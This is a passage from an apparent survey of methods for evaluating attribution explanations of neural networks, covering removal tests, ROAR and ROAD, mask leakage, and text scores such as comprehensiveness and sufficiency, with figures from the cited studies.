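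Diffusion inpainting had the highest *R*. Patches from training images did badly even though their content is natural, because they do not match the rest of the picture. The choice of replacement affected *R* the most, followed by the number of regions and the network, while the shape of the regions mattered least. Simple fills worked better with large regions, and inpainting worked better with small ones, which are easier to fill convincingly.

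The effect of a replacement also depended on how the network was trained. A ResNet-50 trained on heavily altered images still recognised photographs with many flat patches, while the standard version did not. A tester therefore cannot judge a replacement by eye. In a vision transformer, diffusion inpainting and dropping tokens had similar effects on both the output and the internal activations. Because the two methods work so differently, this similarity is some evidence for each.

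#### Why the two removal orders disagree

Let *M* be the area under the MoRF curve and *L* the area under the LeRF curve. A good ranking makes *M* smaller than *R* and *L* larger. Outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the possible improvements over a random ranking are

$$R - M \le R \qquad\text{and}\qquad L - R \le 1 - R.$$

With a harsh replacement, *R* might be 0.2. Even a perfect ranking can then improve on random removal by at most 0.2 in the MoRF test, but by up to 0.8 in the LeRF test. With a gentle replacement and an *R* of 0.8, the limits are 0.8 for MoRF and 0.2 for LeRF. The MoRF test therefore has more room to separate good methods from bad ones when the replacement is gentle, and the LeRF test has more room when it is harsh.

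The experiments fit this account. As *R* rose, the gaps between methods grew in the MoRF test (correlation 0.88) and shrank in the LeRF test (−0.92). MoRF rankings agreed with one another when *R* was high, and LeRF rankings agreed best at medium values. When *R* was low, the random order beat established methods in both tests.

Blücher and colleagues therefore add the two improvements together:

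$$\text{SRG} = (R - M) + (L - R) = L - M$$

They call this the symmetric relevance gain. *R* cancels out, a random ranking scores zero on average, and the upper limit is 1 whatever the replacement. Samek and colleagues described essentially the same measure, the area between perturbation curves, in a 2015 appendix, but Blücher and colleagues remark that later work had not picked it up.

With this measure, the 40 set-ups gave only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across set-ups was 0.0005 under this measure, compared with 0.0110 under MoRF and 0.0128 under LeRF.

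In a final comparison with simple inpainting and 25 regions, Shapley values scored 0.47, LRP 0.35, plain gradients 0.25, integrated gradients 0.23 and gradient times input 0.05. The Shapley values were computed with the same inpainting as the test. When computed with the mean colour instead, they scored 0.40. Using the same replacement as the test therefore gave an advantage, as Pham and colleagues found in text, but Shapley values still ranked first without it.

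#### What the two scores leave open

A high *R* can mean either that the replacement disturbs little or that it removes little. Leaving the image unchanged would keep the output high and earn an excellent score. Blur that leaves the object recognisable, or inpainting that restores it, raises *R* for the same reason.

The symmetric measure also corrects for less than its stability suggests. If the replacement lowers the output by an amount that depends only on how many regions are missing, both curves contain the same error at every step, and subtracting one from the other removes it. If the error depends on which regions are missing, as when one method's top-ranked pixels are scattered and another's form a block, it stays in the result. Forty set-ups can therefore produce the same ranking and still share a bias, although consistent rankings do make it harder to favour a method by choosing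 the set-up.

### Changing pixels without hiding them

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoid replacement altogether. They change every pixel value by a single brightness level out of 255, up or down, in the direction that most increases the network's error:

$$x^*_i = x_i + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\right), \qquad \varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{255}$$

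Here 𝓛 is the training loss for the correct class. People cannot see the change, but it is often enough to make the prediction wrong. The test skips images on which the attack fails. For the rest, it restores the original pixels, highest-scoring first, and the probability of the correct class should recover quickly if the heatmap is good.

They compared this with three ordinary tests: turning pixels black, inserting them into a black image, and inserting them into a blurred one. The comparison covered 14 explanation methods on all 15 pairings of five convolutional networks with three datasets. It also included two dummy maps that should score worse than real explanations, one made of random numbers and one from an edge detector that doesn't use the network.

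| Test | Random map last | Edge map second to last | Steps in the expected direction | Average agreement between rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion to black | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 65% | 0.24 |
| Insertion into black | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 67% | 0.35 |
| Insertion into blur | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 65% | 0.43 |
| Adversarial changes | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 97% | 0.47 |

Deletion to black ranked random numbers last in only 2 of 15 cases, which is strong evidence against it. Its advantage in agreement over insertion into blur is small compared with how much the values vary between pairs of rankings.

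The adversarial test is also biased, however, because it tends to favor maps that resemble the gradient. For a change this small, the loss increases by roughly ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute values, so restoring the pixels with the largest gradients first undoes the most damage per step. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored best, and plain gradients came second. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best map available, but it seems safer to conclude only that it best identifies the pixels to which the network is most sensitive.

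No part of these images has been removed, so the test cannot show how the network would behave without a given part. It is also doubtful that the images count as normal. Nieradzik and colleagues show that the images' brightness statistics barely change, but the attack selects exactly those small changes that make the network err.

### How a tester can detect the problem

A quick way to check a replacement is to apply it to the whole input. If the network still predicts the right class for a fully blurred or inpainted image, the replacement leaks information. If it predicts another class with high confidence, the replacement is evidence for that class.

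The next check is to plot the curve for removing inputs in random order. If random removal destroys the prediction almost at once, the replacement is probably causing most of the drop, and a MoRF test can do little to distinguish methods. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) runs random masking alongside six explanation methods for this purpose, with both zeros and noise as the fill. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends a second reference curve, from a brute-force search for the order that does best on the test. With both curves, the tester can compare a method's score with chance and with the best achievable score.

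The tester should also look at which classes the network predicts for the altered inputs. Sridhar and colleagues use a measure that Jain and colleagues introduced. Let *p(c)* be the share of intact inputs that the network assigns to class *c*, and *q(c)* the share after random masking:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q(c)\,\ln\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}$$

If a network calls half of the intact scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37. If the two proportions were equal, it would be zero. The measure misses errors that cancel out between classes, and some shift may be legitimate, because "healthy" is a sensible answer when a mask hides the tumour. Built-in support for missing values does not guarantee a low bias. On two medical datasets, Sridhar and colleagues found that a decision-tree model's own handling of missing values made the bias worse.

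They propose a correction that takes little compute: a linear adjustment of the logits, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the intact ones. It often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. It needs care in a removal test, because the fitting pushes predictions toward the original answer even when the mask has hidden the evidence for it.

Jain and colleagues ran the most direct check on the whole test, which is to score explanations computed for other networks. If a heatmap from a different architecture scores as well as the network's own, the set-up cannot measure faithfulness to that network. A tester whose set-up passes this check should still repeat the comparison with a replacement that fails in the opposite way, for example using the mean colour as well as inpainting. The tester should also avoid scoring any method with the same replacement it used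 to produce its explanations. If the two replacements rank the methods differently, the tester should report both rankings.

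## Retraining the model on inputs with parts removed

A better replacement value makes damaged inputs less strange, but the network has still never trained on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The test removes pixels from every image in a collection, trains a new network on the damaged images and measures its accuracy.

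### How ROAR works

1. Train a network in the normal way and use the explanation method to score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring share of pixels with the mean value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture, from a random start, on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
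5. Do the same for each share of removed pixels: 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

The faster the retrained model's accuracy falls as a larger share of the input is removed, the better the explanation method. Hooker and colleagues include two controls that don't use the network: a random ranking and an edge detector.

The random ranking also shows why they retrain. On ImageNet, their ResNet-50 was right 76.7% of the time. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. The images therefore still contained most of the information that the first network seemed to have lost.

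### Methods that lost to a random ranking

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on ImageNet and on photographs of dishes (Food 101) and birds (Birdsnap). The basic methods were gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. The others square these scores or combine 15 sets of them, each computed on a noisy copy of the image. SmoothGrad averages the 15 sets, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance.

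These are the accuracies, in percent, after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed. A lower number is better for the explanation method.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradients | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
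| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradients) | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad (gradients) | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

All three basic methods did worse than a random ranking of pixels. Hooker and colleagues say this held whatever share of the pixels was removed, but their figures show guided backpropagation slightly ahead of random on all three datasets at 10%. Plain SmoothGrad did even worse than the gradients it averages. With 90% of the pixels removed in the order SmoothGrad ranked them, networks still reached 65.0% accuracy on Birdsnap, almost as much as on intact images.

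The basic methods did poorly partly because pixels were removed in signed order. Hooker and colleagues ranked the raw scores, so pixels with large negative scores were removed last. When they squared the scores first, so that only size counted, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. Squaring alone does not explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better, and Hooker and colleagues leave that question open. They observed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove scattered pixels.

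They also ran the reverse test, in which they kept the highest-scoring pixels, removed the rest and retrained. The methods' results differed much less in this test than in ROAR, and some contradicted ROAR's results. VarGrad did best in ROAR, but when they kept only 10% of each ImageNet image, its choice of pixels gave an accuracy of 53.4%, compared with 63.6% for a random choice and 71.0% for guided backpropagation's choice.

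The test takes a lot of computation. The 18 methods, five shares, two tests and three collections required 540 damaged datasets, with five networks trained on each. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) planned a much smaller comparison, with eight methods, five shares and three runs each, but still had to use the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too long.

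### The retrained network is a different network

The explanation describes the original network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of networks retrained on the modified inputs. Hooker and colleagues raise this objection and reply that if accuracy drops more than it does for a random ranking, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not drop, either those pixels were not useful to the network or other pixels carry the same information.

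Their own artificial example shows how much the change of network matters. Each data point has 16 inputs,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}{10},$$

and the label is 1 if *z* is positive. Only the first four entries of **a** differ from zero, so only four inputs carry any trace of *z*. All 16 contain the shared noise η, and **ε** is a little separate noise for each input. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the inputs in what they call the worst order, starting with the twelve that do not contain *z*. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed level until all twelve were gone.

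They conclude that a test without retraining rewards a completely wrong ranking. But a linear model fitted to these data also gives weight to the twelve inputs, because they reveal η and so help to cancel the noise in the four informative ones. Removing the twelve harms this model, but a new model can learn to cancel the noise using the four informative inputs alone. The ranking is the worst possible one for finding which inputs hold information about the label, but not for finding which inputs the first model used.

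In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove that an explanation containing no information about the model can get a better ROAR score than one that does. Suppose an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first. An explanation marks the first pixel as important for some models and the second for others. When it marks the second, ROAR removes that pixel, and a retrained network can still predict the label from the first. An explanation that marks the first pixel for every model contains no information about the model, yet it gets a better ROAR score because ROAR always removes the pixel that determines the label.

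### Redundant inputs

Redundant words, like "great" and "superb" in the invented film review, are a problem for ROAR too. If the original network relies on only one of them and ROAR removes it, the retrained network learns to use the other, and accuracy stays high. Li and colleagues saw this on most of their tasks when they retrained networks without dimension 31 of the word vectors.

A flat ROAR curve is therefore hard to interpret. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that three methods, including integrated gradients, could be used to remove up to 70% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images before accuracy fell. Either the methods chose unimportant pixels, or they chose important ones and the remaining pixels held enough information to compensate.

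*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) deals with redundancy in text by recomputing the importance scores. Its test, recursive ROAR, masks the top 10% of the words, retrains the network, computes new scores from the retrained network, and masks another 10%, continuing until every word is masked. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", the first round might mask "great". The retrained network then has to rely on "liked", so a faithful method should now rank that word first, and the next round masks it. The test replaces words with a mask token instead of deleting them, which keeps the text the same length.

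On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, with a linear model's weights as the explanation, the recursive test removed the inputs in the ideal order, but ordinary ROAR did not. The two tests also differed on real data, including a task to detect diabetes from health records that averaged 2,207 tokens and repeated a lot of information. In ordinary ROAR, the gradient ranking was indistinguishable from a random one, but in the recursive test it did much better.

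Steps of 10% can still remove too much at once. With RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, masking the 10% of tokens in a diabetes record that integrated gradients ranked highest (about 51 tokens) lowered performance to 65%. Masking ten tokens, one at a time with retraining after each, lowered it to 55%. Many of the 51 tokens chosen from a single ranking apparently repeat one another.

Madsen and colleagues compared four methods on eight datasets, using RoBERTa and a bidirectional LSTM with attention. Their score is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, as a percentage of the area if performance fell to its minimum at once. Zero means no better than random. RoBERTa has many attention layers and no standard way to turn them into one score per word, so they tested attention only in the LSTM. Four of the eight datasets show the pattern:

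| Task | Network | Attention | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | LSTM | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| | RoBERTa | – | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | LSTM | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| | RoBERTa | – | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes records | LSTM | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| | RoBERTa | – | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
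| Questions that need three facts (bAbI-3) | LSTM | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| | RoBERTa | – | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

No method was best for every task and network. Integrated gradients did best on sentence pairs with RoBERTa and worst on the same task with the LSTM. It also needs about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, and these results rarely justify the extra computation. Attention did well on most tasks, despite the earlier arguments against treating it as an explanation. Some of the numbers are uncertain, especially for RoBERTa on the three-fact questions, where results varied widely between training runs. Even without those cases, the results show that a method's faithfulness depends on both the task and the network.

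Recomputing the scores solves the redundancy problem, but after the first round the ranking explains a network trained on masked text rather than the original network. Madsen and colleagues accept this and say that their test evaluates a method on a type of network, not on one particular trained copy.

### The shape of the mask can reveal the class

Retraining also creates a problem, because the new network can learn from which pixels are missing. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so ROAR blanks out the left side of some images and the right side of others. The retrained network can get the answer just by locating the blank area, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score.

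When the test removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, the same leak helps bad explanations. A map that ranks the top of the image lowest for one class and the bottom lowest for the other doesn't identify the evidence, but a retrained network can tell the classes apart perfectly by where the pixels are missing.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse the leak with mutual information, *I*(*A*; *B*), which measures how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask of removed pixels and *x′* the image after filling. Then

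$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x').$$

The left side limits the accuracy that any retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask's shape. The third is the part of that information missing from the filled image, and it offsets the second. If the fill is a constant colour, the image shows exactly where the mask was, so the third term is zero and the second counts in full.

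To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks from CIFAR-10 images, without any pixel values. It classified almost 80% of the images correctly when the masks came from a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

#### Filling the gaps less visibly

Their remedy is a fill that is hard to spot. Noisy linear imputation sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with twice as much weight on direct neighbours as on diagonal ones:

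$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If some of a missing pixel's neighbours are missing too, their equations depend on one another, and the computer solves them together. Adding a little random noise keeps a network from recognising filled pixels by the exact formula. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to find the filled pixels, and it made almost no errors when the fill was a constant colour but many more with the new fill.

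They then noticed that retraining hardly changed the results, so they dropped it. The test without retraining is called ROAD, for "remove and debias". For one explanation method on CIFAR-10, ROAD took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

The evidence for ROAD consists of rank correlations between different versions of the test, each of which ranked the same eight explanation methods.

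| Versions compared | CIFAR-10, constant | CIFAR-10, noisy linear | Food 101, constant | Food 101, noisy linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MoRF and LeRF, neither retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| MoRF with and without retraining | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| LeRF with and without retraining | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The results on both collections support skipping retraining, at least for these eight methods, all variants of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. The evidence for consistency between the two removal orders is weaker. In ROAD, which does not retrain, the agreement on Food 101 disappeared with the new fill. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease and note that the methods' curves lie close together there, so small differences can change the ranking.

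The leak also probably does not explain most of the disagreement on CIFAR-10. Rong and colleagues tried a third fill, made by a generative network, whose traces were the hardest to detect. If visible masks were the main cause, this fill should have given the best agreement between MoRF and LeRF, but the correlation was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. This may be because the generated content sometimes added new patterns, such as markings on a dog, and deteriorated when most of the image was missing.

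#### The same leak in text

Madsen and colleagues found a similar leak when they masked words. They compute scores for the correct label, so "bad" gets a high score in negative reviews and may get a low one in positive reviews. If the test then masks "bad" only in the negative reviews, its remaining appearances become a sign of a *positive* review. In the three-fact questions, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly when the share of masked words reached 60%, although removing information should not help. Madsen and colleagues argue that the leak can only make a method look less faithful than it is, which is true for tests that remove the top-ranked words but not for tests that keep them.

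#### Blocks and scattered pixels

The shape of a mask matters even if it reveals nothing about the class. Song and colleagues removed either random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same total area from photographs of 200 bird species. With half of the image gone, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy when random pixels were removed and 28.2% when a rectangle was removed. With 90% gone, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. Neither mask depends on a model, but the pixels around scattered gaps show roughly what was there.

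ROAR should therefore give smooth maps better scores, and Song and colleagues found that it does. They blurred maps from several explanation methods and controls on three image collections. Blurring cannot add information about the model, but a Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Across the unblurred maps, a measure of how much neighbouring scores differ accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

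Some improvements may still be real, since blurring can also average out noise in a map and make its ranking more useful. But the results for random rectangles show that a map can gain a large lead in ROAR without using any information about the model, and they cast doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which remove whole objects. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a map's smoothness next to its score. Comparing methods that produce compact regions with random regions of similar shape, instead of random pixels, would also help.

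### Training one model to accept gaps

ROAR trains a new model for every explanation method and every fraction of the input removed. One can instead train a single model on inputs with random gaps and use it for all the tests. Random gaps are unrelated to the class, so the model cannot learn to predict the class from their shape.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a different reason for wanting such a model. They reject Hooker and colleagues' argument that one cannot tell what caused a drop in accuracy. For a single trained model, they argue, the output changed because the tester replaced some words. Their concern is that the model never learned how to respond to the replacement. Suppose someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then explains it by swapping the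 word for a mask token. Every score depends on the output for the mask token, which never appeared in that training. That output reflects factors such as the random starting weights, which nobody expects an explanation to describe.

Their solution, counterfactual training, adds a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. On texts with missing words, models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones, and it hardly mattered any more how the words were removed.

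Removal scores also changed considerably. For each text, Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words and kept the one whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, confidence fell by an average of 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for models trained on incomplete texts. They infer that it is easier to find words whose removal disrupts a model when the damaged text is unfamiliar to it. That seems right, though a model trained on incomplete texts may also have learned to use more of the words, so losing a few matters less.

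#### Masked fine-tuning

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) extends the idea to any amount of masking. RoBERTa's original training masks only about 15% of the words, but a removal test can mask all of them. Madsen and colleagues therefore leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of the words, from 0% to 100%, in each text in the other half.

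The faithfulness test is then recursive ROAR without the retraining. It masks the top 10% of the words, recomputes the scores with the same model, and repeats. Before the outputs are used, a statistical test checks whether the model's internal activations on the masked texts resemble those on randomly masked validation texts. This test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that there are none.

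They applied the method to 16 datasets and nine explanation methods. Methods that compute their scores by masking words were generally more faithful than gradient methods. Because testing now takes little compute, they can also search directly for the order of words that scores best, but that score is then not independent evidence of quality.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) also fine-tunes the model on inputs with random parts removed. During the test, it removes only a random portion of the parts that an explanation ranks highest, so that the altered inputs stay similar to those used in fine-tuning. To check this test, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation method's scores, creating a series of methods whose correct order they knew. On images, time series and text, their test recovered this order better than earlier tests did.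 The order is correct only if the original method was faithful, since noise cannot make a useless ranking worse.

#### A separate evaluator

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) leave the model unchanged and train a second one to evaluate the explanations. They studied methods that train two networks together, a selector that picks a few inputs and a predictor that classifies from those inputs alone. One such method classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel, although no single pixel contains enough evidence for that. The selector had identified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the position of the pixel it chose.

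Retraining would not expose the trick, because a new network can learn the same code. EVAL-X, the evaluator of Jethani and colleagues, can expose it. They train it to predict the label from random subsets of the pixels, in which each pixel has an even chance of being kept regardless of the image. The positions of the kept pixels therefore carry no information about the label during training, so the evaluator has to rely on their values.

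Selectors can also leave out inputs that matter. In an artificial example, the label depends on one of two groups of inputs, and a separate input determines which group. The selector can always omit that separate input, because the predictor can infer which case applies from the group selected. Jethani and colleagues give a medical parallel in which the result of a blood test for heart injury may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of death.

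Hase and colleagues object that EVAL-X is not the model that performs the task, so its scores may not reflect whether an explanation is faithful to that model. If the model relies on a poor cue and an explanation correctly identifies it, EVAL-X will give the explanation a low score because the cue is uninformative.

### What this model used, or what the data hold

| Design | Model that produces the outputs | Gaps in its training | What the result describes |
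|---|---|---|---|
| Removal without retraining, including ROAD | The original | None | What this model used, mixed with the effect of the fill |
| ROAR and recursive ROAR | A new one for each method and share | Those chosen by the explanation | What information about the label remains in the data |
| EVAL-X | One separate evaluator | Random | How well the selected inputs predict the label |
| Counterfactual training and masked fine-tuning | One model trained to accept gaps | Random | What that model uses |
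| *F-Fidelity* | A fine-tuned copy of the original | Random | What the copy uses |

*GANMEX* (2020) makes the same distinction between AOPC, which measures one model, and ROAR, which is more of an indicator of the key features in a dataset. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their common form for faithfulness criteria because ROAR changes the model as well as the input.

A faithful explanation of the newsgroup classifier would rank message headers first, because the classifier relied on them. Under ROAR, a new classifier trained without headers could learn the topic from the text of the posts and remain accurate, so the explanation would get a poor score even though it correctly identified the shortcut. Someone checking a classifier already in use should therefore test that same classifier, replacing the removed parts with something that disturbs it as little as possible. ROAR suits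 researchers who want to know which inputs a task requires.

Masked fine-tuning avoids the choice only if the fine-tuned model is also the one people will use. If a developer fine-tunes a copy just for the test, the copy may have learned to classify without the headers, so the result may not hold for the original.

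## Turning output changes into a score

A removal test produces one output for each altered input, and a score reduces these outputs to a single number. AOPC averages the drops in output. Later scores measure how the output changes when only the top-ranked features remain, count removals until the label changes, or compare each drop with the one predicted from the explanation. These scores can favour different explanations even when every output is measured without error.

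In the formulas below, *S_k* is the set of the *k* highest-ranked inputs, $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with *S* removed, and $x_S$ is the input with only *S* left. *P_c* is the probability the model assigns to the class it predicted for the intact input.

### Deletion and insertion areas

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two scores together with RISE. For the deletion score, they turn the highest-ranked pixels black, a fixed number at a time, until the whole image is black. They plot the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve, so a smaller area is better. For the insertion score, they start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the original pixels in the same order. Here a larger area is better. If *S(t)* is the top-ranked fraction *t* of the pixels, the two areas are

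$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 P_c\big(x_{\setminus S(t)}\big)\,dt, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 P_c\big(x_{S(t)}\big)\,dt .$$

With the same steps, weights and replacement, the deletion area for an image is the intact output minus AOPC, so the two scores rank explanations identically. Insertion adds information because its curve is a least-relevant-first curve read backwards. For example, an image that shows only the top 10% of its pixels has lost the bottom 90%. If insertion and deletion used the same replacement, insertion minus deletion would equal the area between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves, the symmetric measure that Blücher and colleagues recommend.

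Petsiuk and colleagues, however, use a blurred image for insertion and black pixels for deletion. Restoring part of an image onto a plain background creates sharp edges, and an oval region might look like a balloon. Blurring avoids such edges, and it also gave every method a higher score. They prefer black for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. They describe the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible, which is a doubtful aim for a test of faithfulness because black squares can also fool a network by resembling something else, such as a crossword.

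Their results also show how much the network affects both scores. RISE had an insertion area of 0.727 on ResNet50 and 0.666 on VGG16. Petsiuk and colleagues remark that the values are better for ResNet50, as one would expect of the better classifier, but this is true only of insertion. All four methods they compared had a smaller, and therefore better, deletion area on VGG16. Perhaps VGG16 gave lower probabilities throughout, which would shrink both areas whatever the quality of the explanations.

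### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most common scores for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Such a passage is called a rationale. To check whether a model relied on a selected rationale *S*, DeYoung and colleagues remove it in one run and keep nothing else in another:

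$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P_c(x) - P_c(x_{\setminus S}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = P_c(x) - P_c(x_S).$$

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model's confidence falls when the rationale is removed. Sufficiency is confusingly named, since a *low* score is the good result and means that the rationale alone supports the prediction.

If comprehensiveness is negative, the model became more confident without the words that supposedly supported its answer. Negative sufficiency means that the model was more confident with the fragment than with the full text. Lower sufficiency scores count as better, so the one-word question "did" from Feng and colleagues' experiment, which would score −0.13, would rank above a fragment that preserved the output exactly.

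Many explanation methods return scores for all words rather than a selected passage, so the tester has to decide how many words to take. DeYoung and colleagues first suggest the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. They also define a version that averages over several lengths, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\Big[P_c(x) - P_c\big(x_{\setminus S_k}\big)\Big]$$

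Here 𝓑 is the set of five shares, and *S_k* is the set of words in the *k*-th share. The sum starts with an empty set, so the formula divides the sum of five falls by six. Even a ranking that takes the output from 1 to 0 at the first step scores only 0.83.

Three of the five shares are 10% or less, which gives the top of the ranking a lot of weight. These three shares hardly differ in short texts. The benchmark's sentence pairs average 16 tokens, so 1% and 5% are both less than one token, and the result depends on how the software rounds.

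### "Good, not bad"

A hypothetical classifier gives the review "good, not bad" a 0.9 probability of being positive. One explanation ranks "good" as the most important word, and another ranks "not" highest.

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| good, not bad | 0.9 |
| not bad | 0.8 |
| good, bad | 0.5 |
| good | 0.9 |
| not | 0.3 |

| Selected word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
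|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.9 = **0** |
| "not" | 0.9 − 0.5 = **0.4** | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

"Not" scores better on comprehensiveness and "good" scores better on sufficiency, and both results are valid. "Good" is enough for the prediction, but the review is still positive without it because "not bad" is also praise. Removing "not" matters more because "bad" then counts against the film, though "not" means little by itself. Likewise, at the first step of the curves, deletion favours "not" and insertion favours "good".

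In DeYoung and colleagues' results, gradient scores had better comprehensiveness than attention weights on all seven datasets, but attention weights had better sufficiency on five of them, mostly by small margins. They don't claim that their measures are the best, and they prefer to call their leaderboard a "results board" because they favour no single measure.

### Counting removals until the label changes

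Another approach is to keep removing words, highest-ranked first, until the model changes its mind. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, credit this score to Serrano and Smith. For a text of *d* words, it is

$$\min_k \frac{k}{d} \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{label}\big(x_{\setminus S_k}\big) \neq \text{label}(x),$$

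or 1 if the label never changes. A lower value is better. Checking after every word takes many runs, so Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, remove words in steps of 5% of the text. A still simpler score, which they use in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), is the share of texts whose label changes when only the top-ranked word is removed.

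Scores based on label flips are easy to understand, but they discard a lot of information. A prediction at 0.51 may flip after almost any deletion, while one at 0.99 may keep its label even after most of the evidence is deleted. If a network labels an empty text "negative", deleting words from a negative review may never flip the label, however good the ranking is. In "good, not bad", removing "not" leaves the output at exactly 0.5, so whether the label flips depends on how the software treats a tie.

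### Comparing predicted and observed changes

All of these scores either remove an input completely or leave it alone, so a word with a relevance score of 0.9 counts the same as one with 0.2 once both are selected. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) rightly objects to this, but it also says that the scores ignore the "grayscale" that Jacovi and Goldberg had called for. Jacovi and Goldberg used that term to mean that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful, and comprehensiveness already gives a graded answer.

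Relevance scores can also be read as predictions. If two words have scores of 0.3 and 0.2, removing both should lower the output by 0.5. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, turn this into a property called Sensitivity-*n*. An explanation has it if, for every set *S* of exactly *n* inputs,

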